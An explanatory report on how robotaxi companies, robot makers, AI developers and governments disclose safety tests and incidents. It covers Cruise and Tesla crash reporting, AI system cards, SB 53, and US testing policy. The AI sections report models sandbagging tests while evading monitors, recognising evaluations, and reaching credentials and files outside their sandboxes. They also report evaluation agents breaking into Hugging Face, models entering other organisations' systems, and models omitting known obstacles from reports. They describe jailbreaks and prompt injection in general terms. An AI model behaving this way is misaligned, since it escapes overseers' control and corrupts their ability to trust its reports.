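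Cruise met officials the next day, and the two sides later disagreed about what Cruise had shown them. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise never mentioned any further movement. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage ten days after the meeting. Cruise said it had shown the DMV the complete video. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate reported in January 2024 that employees had meant to play the whole video instead of describing the events, but that poor internet connections had interrupted it in some meetings. Nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud, though more than 100 of its employees already knew about it. The firm found no plan to deceive, but it criticised Cruise's leaders for poor judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators. Because Cruise commissioned the investigation,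 the report's admissions deserve more weight than its excuses.

Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and three penalties followed in 2024.

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
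| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 | A false report to influence a federal investigation |

The three penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permit hurt Cruise much more. It never regained permission to operate cars without a driver in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the following year. All three penalties were for what Cruise failed to tell officials, which gives other companies a strong reason to report fully. But officials discovered the omission only because a recording existed and one agency talked to another. The public could not have discovered it from Cruise's first crash report.

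### Tesla's robotaxi reports

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with safety monitors in the cars. It reported its crashes to NHTSA but asked the agency to withhold every crash narrative from the public. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* (2026), no other operator of automated cars did this, and Waymo, Zoox and the rest supplied detailed accounts. Tesla argued that publication would harm it financially because competitors could use the narratives to judge its progress. It withdrew the request in May 2026, and all 17 narratives became public. They cover crashes from July 2025 to March 2026.

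| What happened, according to Tesla | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle or rider ran into the Tesla | 8 |
| The software drove into a stationary object, such as a chain, a pole or a parked truck | 5 |
| A remote operator drove the car into something | 2 |
| A dog ran into the road and touched the car | 1 |
| A tyre burst on uneven pavement and the car touched a curb | 1 |

In the first remote-control crash of a Tesla robotaxi, in July 2025, the car would not move forward and the safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took control, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator drove into a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Neither car was carrying passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* (2026). Other companies' remote staff usually advise the software without driving the car.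 Tesla had told lawmakers in 2025 that its operators could drive the cars, but outsiders could not see that this had led to crashes until the crash narratives were published.

The narratives made Tesla's software look better than the count of 17 crashes had suggested, because other people caused about half of them. Electrek, which had often criticised the secrecy, said so. The narratives also revealed a weakness in the back-up arrangements that nobody had been able to discuss before. However, Tesla wrote the narratives itself, and an independent investigator might assign blame differently. For example, one car was creeping forward at 2 mph when an SUV hit it from behind, and hesitant driving may have contributed to that crash.

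Since then Tesla has reported more crashes under remote control. In May 2026 an operator hit a tree stump in Houston, and Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) says this was the first report in which Tesla formally listed the driver as remote. By September there were five such crashes among 36 reports, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026). Crash reports include only collisions, which is why every remote intervention in them ended in one, a fact Electrek emphasizes. The operators might have freed thousands of cars without hitting anything. Tesla doesn't disclose how often they step in, so nobody outside the company can tell whether five crashes is a lot.

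Tesla has also continued to withhold narratives for its Level 2 systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, calculates that Tesla accounts for about 85% of all Level 2 reports and redacts 99.9% of its narratives, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Tesla's large share of reports doesn't prove that its systems are more dangerous, because its customers probably drive more miles with such systems than anyone else's. Lambert and his colleagues at Electrek match the remaining fields, such as city, month, time and speed, with local news stories about fatal accidents. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report that this work had identified three more deaths by November 2026. Journalists can identify the place and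 the victim this way, but not what the software did.

### Miles and chance

If Tesla's cars had driven 0.5 million miles by their 17th crash, their rate would be 34 crashes per million miles. If they had driven 2 million miles, it would be 8.5. Both mileages are hypothetical, but a reader with only the crash reports couldn't choose between them.

Chance adds a second uncertainty. If crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number over a given distance follows a Poisson distribution, so a fleet that averages 17 crashes over that distance will sometimes have 12 and sometimes 23. If a fleet has 17 crashes, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying average is about 10 to 27. With an average at the low end, 17 or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and with an average at the high end, 17 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

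| Miles driven (hypothetical) | Crashes per million miles | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 34 | 20 to 54 |
| 2 million | 8.5 | 5 to 14 |

The two ranges don't overlap, so in this example not knowing the mileage adds more uncertainty than chance does. Tesla could remove most of the uncertainty by publishing the mileage.

People have tried to estimate that number themselves. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes an Electrek estimate of one crash every 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles. Electrek extrapolated the mileage from the paid miles in Tesla's financial results, so any unpaid driving would lower the crash rate. Even if the mileage is right, the Poisson range for 14 crashes runs from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000.

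To calculate a crash rate, the crashes and miles must also come from the same driving. In October 2026 Tesla announced that its cars had covered more than 3.11 million driverless miles since January without an injury. According to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), an article the site produced with AI and then edited, that figure leaves out miles with safety monitors on board. By then Tesla had reported 43 robotaxi crashes to NHTSA, but dividing 43 by 3.11 million would give the wrong rate because many of those crashes happened with a monitor in the car. Comparisons with human drivers have a similar problem, since people rarely report minor contact such as touching a curb at 2 mph, which one of Tesla's cars did.

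### The Cybercab's safety certification

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve a model before it goes on the road. Some of those standards assume a human driver, including one that requires a foot control for the brakes.

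NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. It covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The agency wants to examine the process and technical data behind the certification, including the extent to which Tesla decided that some standards did not apply to the car. A week later it sent Tesla 21 requests for information, which the company had to answer under oath. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. Rivers (2026) reported on 6 November, in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, that the company's public response is one sentence declaring the entire file confidential business information.

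NHTSA can still read the full answer, and parts of the file may be trade secrets. But passengers can't find out how a car without a brake pedal satisfies a rule about brake pedals, and it is hard to see how every word of a legal argument about federal standards could help a competitor.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also has a car with an unusual design, but it took a more public route by applying for an exemption, which NHTSA granted in July 2026. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) lists the eight standards the exemption covers, including those on brakes, rear visibility and crash protection, and reports that NHTSA attached conditions. Anyone can therefore see which requirements Zoox's car doesn't fully meet. When a company certifies its own car, the public learns this only if the company discloses it or NHTSA publishes its findings.

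Disclosure about Cybercab crashes also depends on legal categories. Tesla reported eight crashes in the car's first two months, four in the robotaxi service and four with a test driver using a Level 2 system, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026). The reports on the four robotaxi crashes include narratives, and those crashes were minor, at 5 mph or less. Tesla withheld the narratives for the other four, which included more serious crashes, such as a collision at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia and two crashes with injuries.

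### Records for other robots

The Standing General Order applies to vehicles that companies develop mainly for use on public roads, including small driverless delivery vans. These vans can also need an exemption from the safety standards. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) mentions that NHTSA is reviewing a request from Robomart, which makes a low-speed delivery vehicle. A knee-high robot that carries groceries along the pavement probably falls outside the order, and no federal agency collects reports of its collisions in a similar way. For most other machines, the public records concern injuries to workers, patients or customers.

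| Machine | Main public record in the United States | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles on roads | NHTSA's crash reports | Miles travelled |
| Pavement delivery robots | Whatever a state or city chooses to collect and publish | A national record |
| Factory and warehouse robots, including humanoids | Severe injury reports to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Tests, near misses, hours of use and states that run their own workplace safety agencies |
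| Surgical robots, and care equipment that counts as a medical device | The FDA's database of adverse events | The number of times people used the device |
| Household robots | Recalls, and complaints on the government website SaferProducts.gov | Makers' own tests |

These records are better than nothing, but they have weaknesses. OSHA receives a report when an employee loses a finger or is hospitalized, and researchers have to search the descriptions for words such as "robot" to find the relevant cases. In the FDA's database, a team led by Homa Alemzadeh found 144 deaths among more than 10,000 reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, but a report doesn't establish that the robot caused the death.

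Care robots fall into different regulatory categories. A powered hoist that lifts a patient out of bed is a medical device, so its maker must report serious injuries to the FDA. A companion robot that reminds the same patient to take her pills may not be a medical device. Humanoid robots have no separate register, and the public mostly sees demonstrations that their makers choose to film. If a humanoid falls over 50 times in a warehouse trial without hurting anyone, its maker doesn't have to tell the public.

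### IEEE 7001 and the ethical black box

Reports of injuries also don't explain why a robot behaved as it did. In 2021 IEEE, an international engineering association, published IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard for this kind of transparency that covers both physical robots and software that acts autonomously. It defines separate levels of transparency for five audiences: users, the general public including bystanders, bodies that certify safety, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The levels run from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5, and the standard words them so that an assessor can check whether a system meets them.

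For users, level 1 requires documents that explain how the system will behave in typical situations, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3 the user can ask the robot why it just did something and get an immediate answer, and at level 4 the user can ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation. A care robot that explains itself well but keeps no log might reach level 4 for its user and level 0 for investigators.

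Buyers and regulators can use the standard's levels to state their requirements. A hospital could require level 3 for nurses and a higher level for investigators. The standard doesn't specify which levels a given robot ought to reach, though, and it deals with explaining a system's behaviour more than with publishing test results. A maker could score well for investigators without releasing any figures on how often its robot fails.

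In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, named after the flight recorders in aircraft. It would keep a continuous, time-stamped record of what a robot's sensors detected, what its motors did and, where possible, what its software decided. They argued that without such a recorder, investigators may be unable to find out why an accident happened, and so nobody could be held responsible for it or prevent the next one.

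The Tempe investigation supports the argument for recorders in a common format. The NTSB could correct the impression left by the dashboard video because Uber's car had stored what its software was doing in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. But investigators needed Uber's help to interpret the data, and a common format would reduce that dependence. Cruise's car recorded the dragging, yet officials left a meeting without knowing about it. Recorders therefore also need rules on who may read the data and how soon.

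Recorders in home robots would raise a privacy problem that aircraft recorders mostly don't, because a care robot's cameras would capture its owner undressing, her visitors and her medicines. A recorder could store less, for instance by overwriting its data every few hours unless something goes wrong, but the recording of an injury that nobody notices until the next day might then be lost.

Winfield and Jirotka also wanted the recorder to be part of an established, public process for investigating accidents. Aviation has such a process, and the NTSB can investigate a crash involving a self-driving car. No comparable body routinely investigates when a robot in a care home lets someone fall. That person's family would have to ask the manufacturer for the recording or sue to get it.

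## What AI developers publish about their tests

Most of what the public knows about tests of AI models comes from documents developers write themselves, especially the system cards they publish with major models. NHTSA provides a form for crash reports, but no regulator provides one for system cards. The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides how to describe them.

### One system card, test by test

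OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September 2026, the day it began releasing the model. The summary at the front includes unfavorable findings. Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, and is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors detecting it.

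The table shows what developers publish about five of the tests. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction meant to override a model's legitimate ones, often hidden in a web page or document that the model reads.

| Test | Task | Conditions | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production Benchmarks | Respond safely in difficult conversations modelled on real use | The model alone, without the product's other safeguards | OpenAI |
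| Under-18 tests | Keep to stricter limits for teenagers in six areas, including self-harm and eating disorders | Protections for teenagers switched on | OpenAI |
| Fixed jailbreaks | Refuse prompts that seek help with biological, violent or cyber harm | The model alone; half the prompts come from an attacker not used in training | OpenAI |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Resist attackers that adapt to the model's answers | The model alone; one harmful answer counts as failure | OpenAI |
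| Prompt injection | Ignore malicious instructions | Automated attacks | OpenAI, with further tests in collaboration with the security company Gray Swan |

Most of the jailbreak results probably understate how well ChatGPT resists attack, because OpenAI ran those tests without the product's extra filters. The under-18 results include the protections, so readers can't compare the two sets.

The choice of questions also affects the scores. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and wrote the fixed jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models. Suppose that two models each fail on 10% of prompts, but on different ones. A test made up only of the first model's failures would give it a score of zero and the second 100%, though they fail equally often. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models' low scores on the jailbreak prompts are expected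 because the prompts were written to defeat them. The comparison between Astra and Sol therefore probably exaggerates the improvement, and the card doesn't include enough information to work out by how much.

The multi-turn test better measures the risk from a determined attacker, because OpenAI reports how often the model withstands a given number of attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that resists each one 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row (0.99 to the power of 100), so a single-attempt score of 99% would make it sound much safer than it is against such an attacker.

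OpenAI reports that robustness to prompt injections hidden in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cuts successful attacks from about 38 in every 1,000 to about 2. An attacker who can plant thousands of instructions would still expect some to work.

The descriptions of these five tests don't include pass marks. OpenAI says it tests the model without safeguards to ensure that its behaviour "meets our safety bar", but it doesn't say what that bar is. It reports that Astra did as well as Sol or better on all the safety tests, but readers who don't know whether Sol was safe enough learn little from this about whether Astra is. The descriptions also don't explain who or what graded the answers, which matters because an automated grader can make the same mistake thousands of times. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so a parent can't learn from the under-18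 results how often ChatGPT gives a teenager dangerous advice.

Outsiders ran some of the tests. OpenAI's card has separate sections on work by the UK's AISI and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. For the other tests, readers have only the company's own account.

OpenAI also changed the card after publishing it. On 9 September it added a warning that passing its alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions, doesn't show that the model is reliable elsewhere. It removed a chart "to reduce confusion". On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the test. OpenAI deserves credit for listing these changes at the top of the card, but any journalist who quoted the health scores in the first two weeks would have published wrong figures.

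### What outsiders need to judge a test

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, has set out what a report on an AI evaluation should contain. According to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), evaluators should explain what question the test is meant to answer and for which kind of use. They should describe the method, including how they scored the answers and how often people checked an automated grader, in enough detail for readers to see whether it measures what it is meant to measure. They should also identify the exact model version and settings, give the uncertainty in the results, and disclose any relationship with the developer.

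Test settings can change results considerably. In an August 2026 document on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the model that way, and capability tests at the highest, to find the most it can do. Both choices are sensible, but the safety scores are weak evidence of how safe the model is at higher reasoning settings. Readers can recognize this limit only if they know which setting was used.

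ISED illustrates the uncertainty in test scores with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that score is 74% to 89%, so another model that scored 87 might be no better. Each model would have to answer about 600 questions before a four-point gap was larger than chance would usually produce. OpenAI gives confidence intervals for Astra's fixed jailbreak tests and notes that a fall in Astra's score on hateful images was too small to be statistically significant.

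How well a test result applies to other settings depends on whom the test was meant to represent. A test with one attempt per question may represent an ordinary user, but not somebody who rephrases a forbidden request hundreds of times. It is harder to judge how well a result applies when a model suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside the test environment in 3.1% of more than 1,800 test scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Some of that fall could come from the model recognising the test, but the percentages alone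 don't show how much.

ISED's list omits the pass mark, which many readers need most. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards at length, complains about this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic had people use Mythos 5.2 on research tasks to help decide whether it crossed the company's second threshold for biological risk. Graders have never given one of the resulting reports more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the threshold, but he wants Anthropic to explain what kind of score would have crossed it. Without that explanation, a developer can decide after each small improvement that the model is still below the threshold.

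Even when a developer publishes a threshold, its tests may not show whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test of how well a model can run a covert influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual training to refuse scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the scores were so high that the test could no longer distinguish between models. Those are fair criticisms of the test, but if a high score doesn't count as crossing the threshold, the test could never have shown that the model crossed it, and Anthropic needed a better one before releasing the model.

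Some system cards make it easier to see which tests a developer used to decide whether a model had reached a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, lists these tests separately from "additional informational assessments". According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, the first of its publicly released models to do so. OpenAI also reported that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work.

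Outside evidence lets readers dispute a developer's judgement. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. Mowshowitz cites a later estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, of about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. He argues that Anthropic can't be confident that Mythos 5.2 is below the company's threshold for accelerating AI research. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, so it doesn't prove him right. But he could base his argument on an outside estimate because Anthropic gave METR access and METR published what it found. Anthropic ran most of the tests in the Fable 5.1 card itself, so readers have no outside results to compare with those.

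### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure how much AI companies disclose. Their index has 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company could publish, and a company scores a point for each one it satisfies. The indicators cover how the company built the model, including the data and computing power it used; the model itself, including its capabilities and risks; and how people use it. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that when the index began in 2023, the team published the scoring protocol and a justification for every score, so a company or a critic can challenge any point.

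*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the most recent edition, came out in December 2025 and covers 13 companies. It gives IBM the highest score, 95 out of 100, and xAI and Midjourney the lowest, 14 each. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release. *Transparency in AI is on the decline* also reports that xAI and Midjourney published nothing about the risks of their models or how they reduce those risks.

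Wan and colleagues changed some of the indicators and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, which pulled the average down. The 18-point fall therefore doesn't mean that the same companies all became more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) explains that seven companies submitted their own reports and the researchers prepared the other six, including Anthropic's. A company that fills in its own report can disclose something new to gain a point, while the researchers can only use what they find.

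The index is also a poor guide to how well companies report on their tests. Companies earn a point for each item they disclose, whatever the disclosure reveals, and many of the items concern matters other than testing, such as data. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the others on how they built their models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. This may be because business customers ask where the data came from. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, but the score isn't evidence that IBM tests its models better than OpenAI does.

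Stanford HAI concludes that a company's transparency depends mainly on whether its managers choose to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. If so, companies that publish little will probably continue to do so unless a law requires more. The index is a useful baseline for measuring the effect of such laws, because the models it scored, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, all came out before the first American state law on the subject took effect.

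### Laws that require publication

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, which thresholds they use and what they do when a model reaches one. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. They can publish this information in a system card.

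SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't require a company to publish its tests on eating disorders, health advice or racial bias, so OpenAI's publication of its under-18 results is voluntary under this law. The law would also allow a company to replace a 200-page card with a summary of a few pages on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

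Companies can black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. This rule is stricter than the one that let Tesla withhold its crash narratives, because the public at least gets a reason. A company that breaks the law or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

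Developers give other information only to the state. They must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. California's public records law doesn't apply to these reports. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed. Because so few companies build these models, the summary will have to be vague to keep them anonymous.

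New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law. Large developers must publish information about their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish a report each year. The penalty for a repeat violation is up to $3 million.

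| Law | In force | What the public sees | What only the authority sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Safety framework; summary of catastrophic-risk tests at release; annual summary of incidents from 2027 | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Safety protocols; the new office's annual report | Incident reports |
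| EU, general-purpose AI rules | 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 | Summary of training content; sometimes a summary of safety reports | Technical documents, including test results, on request; incident reports |

Illinois's SB 315 adds audits starting in 2028. California requires a company to disclose how much it used outside evaluators but doesn't require it to use any, so an audit would fill a gap. An auditor with access to a developer's logs could determine whether the company ran tests that it left out of the system card.

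The quality of audits will depend on the standards behind them, though. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) note that auditors in other industries have formal training and accreditation and compare a company with a standard set in advance. For AI, both the standards and the training and accreditation are at an early stage. The paper also distinguishes audits, which examine a system's results, from assurance, which also examines the process that produced them. An auditor of results could check that the model in a system card did score 99.79%, but somebody would have to examine how the company chose the test to find out whether it had picked an easy one. Kim and colleagues tried their assurance method on a tool that labels business documents and another that allocates housing, and interviewed six experts, who found the method broadly sound. It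 would need much more testing before being used on a model like Astra.

The European Union's AI Act requires more testing than California's rules but less publication. Its rules for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "systemic risk". The developer of a model with systemic risk must run and document evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and give the office its technical documents, including test results, on request. The only document the Act makes every developer of a general-purpose model publish is a summary of the model's training content.

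The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, goes a little further. Signatories send the AI Office a full report on each model with systemic risk. They publish a shortened version only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Anthropic names both the EU code and SB 53 in its Fable 5.1 card as regimes it has to satisfy. The card contains much more than either requires the company to publish.

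In the United States, no federal law requires publication, and the government's pre-release testing framework and the White House accord of September 2026 are both voluntary. European officials can ask for test results that the public will never see. Californians can read a summary, but state officials have no general power to check it against the original tests. O'Neill's division between a full record for experts and a few checkable claims for the public would need both official access to test results and public summaries.

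### Disclosure after the Hugging Face break-in

Information about a failed test can reach the public before the developer discloses it, as it did after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents, running in an internal cybersecurity evaluation, were probably responsible. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

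Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published reports on the same day in August. The first announcements had established that a break-in happened and whose agents were behind it. The August reports added that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR found that the agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. It also concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers.

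Another developer that read only the July announcements might have looked for one badly secured test environment. After reading METR's report, it would also check whether agents in separate runs could reach each other, and whether its own scoring gave them a reason to look outside the environment. METR's judgement about motive is less certain than its count of agents, because it relies on interpreting what the agents wrote. METR and Redwood also depended on OpenAI for most of the records, because the agents ran on its systems. The NTSB depended on Uber in a similar way after the Tempe crash, but it has legal powers to obtain evidence that METR and Redwood lack.

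The incident also changed later system cards. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes stricter controls on training and testing that it introduced after the incident. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added an explanation of how one of its alignment tests related to the incident. Without it, readers could not tell whether the test was fair or closely resembled what the model had already seen in training.

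Anthropic took longer to report its own incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, with the earliest case dating from April. By its August risk report, it had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In the Fable 5.1 card, it attributed this change to greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures. It also reported in the card that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment. Anthropic rated this incident low in severity and included it for transparency, though SB 53 probably didn't require it to.

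SB 53 probably wouldn't have forced OpenAI to publish anything about Hugging Face. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe as the law defines it. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents' behaviour met that definition. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to tell only the Office of Emergency Services, which would have kept the report confidential.

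A robotaxi company whose car hits a pedestrian in San Francisco has five days to report it to NHTSA, which publishes the report online. If an AI developer's model enters another organisation's network, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell even that organisation. Hugging Face found such an intrusion itself, but a smaller company with weaker security might never have noticed.

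## What government testers publish and withhold

A government that tests AI models can tell the public things that developers leave out of their system cards. The United States did this until the spring of 2026, when it stopped publishing results. It has since refused to release the rules under which it reviews new models. The United Kingdom tests models from some of the same companies and still publishes results for named models.

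### The DeepSeek evaluations

The American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and took its present name, CAISSI, in 2026. In late 2024 the centre and its British counterpart published joint reports on their pre-release tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

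In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on it were about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026.

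CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test these models, because anyone can download them. Other researchers can run the same models and dispute the figures, which is important because a US agency has an interest in finding that a Chinese competitor's products are unsafe. The 2025 evaluation also gave Americans some information about their own companies' models, because it compared them with DeepSeek's. Closed models stay on the developer's servers, so a government tester usually needs the company's cooperation to test one before release.

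### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI innovation and security. CBS News reports that he had called off signing an earlier version because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. The order treats tests separately from the rules for using them.

Section 3(a) directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), the benchmarks assess cyber capability, and the Treasury Secretary shares responsibility for them with the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A developer could therefore learn that its model is covered without learning how it scored.

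Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework for reviewing covered models. A developer that takes part asks the government whether its model is covered and, if it is, gives the government up to 30 days of exclusive access before any other outsider gets the model. Selected "trusted partners" then get it before the general public. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, began a lawsuit over the framework. Its *Complaint* (2026) points out that section 3(b), unlike 3(a), doesn't make anything classified.

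A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. On 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser about reports that CAISI had instructions to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He supported the NSA's new role but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Citing competition with China, he wrote that published findings help American researchers and developers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

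In November Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described a centre that had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House will tone down findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Outsiders will find it hard to tell who is right while the centre isn't publishing its research.

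The White House didn't answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre, so the public has no official explanation for the halt, although members of Congress began asking for one in August. Other organisations still publish some of the centre's work, as Scale AI did with the DualChem results.

The government also showed in June that it didn't have to wait for companies to volunteer. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau relied on its power over exports, which Protect Democracy alleges nobody had used to control access to an AI model before. A few days before the bureau lifted the restrictions on 30 June, OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its new models to trusted partners. A developer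 deciding whether to join a voluntary review would surely remember both cases.

### A framework shown to selected companies

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework was finished. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day the White House met with selected companies to go through it.

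Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from people who were briefed on those meetings and spoke to reporters. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) summarises their accounts. The framework reportedly covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, without clearly defining either condition. During the 30-day review, officials from several parts of the administration examine the model in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the developer's employees face limits on using it. Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt.

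The exemption for open models makes the secrecy more harmful. Outsiders can test open models themselves, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, but the framework applies to closed models, where outsiders depend most on someone with better access.

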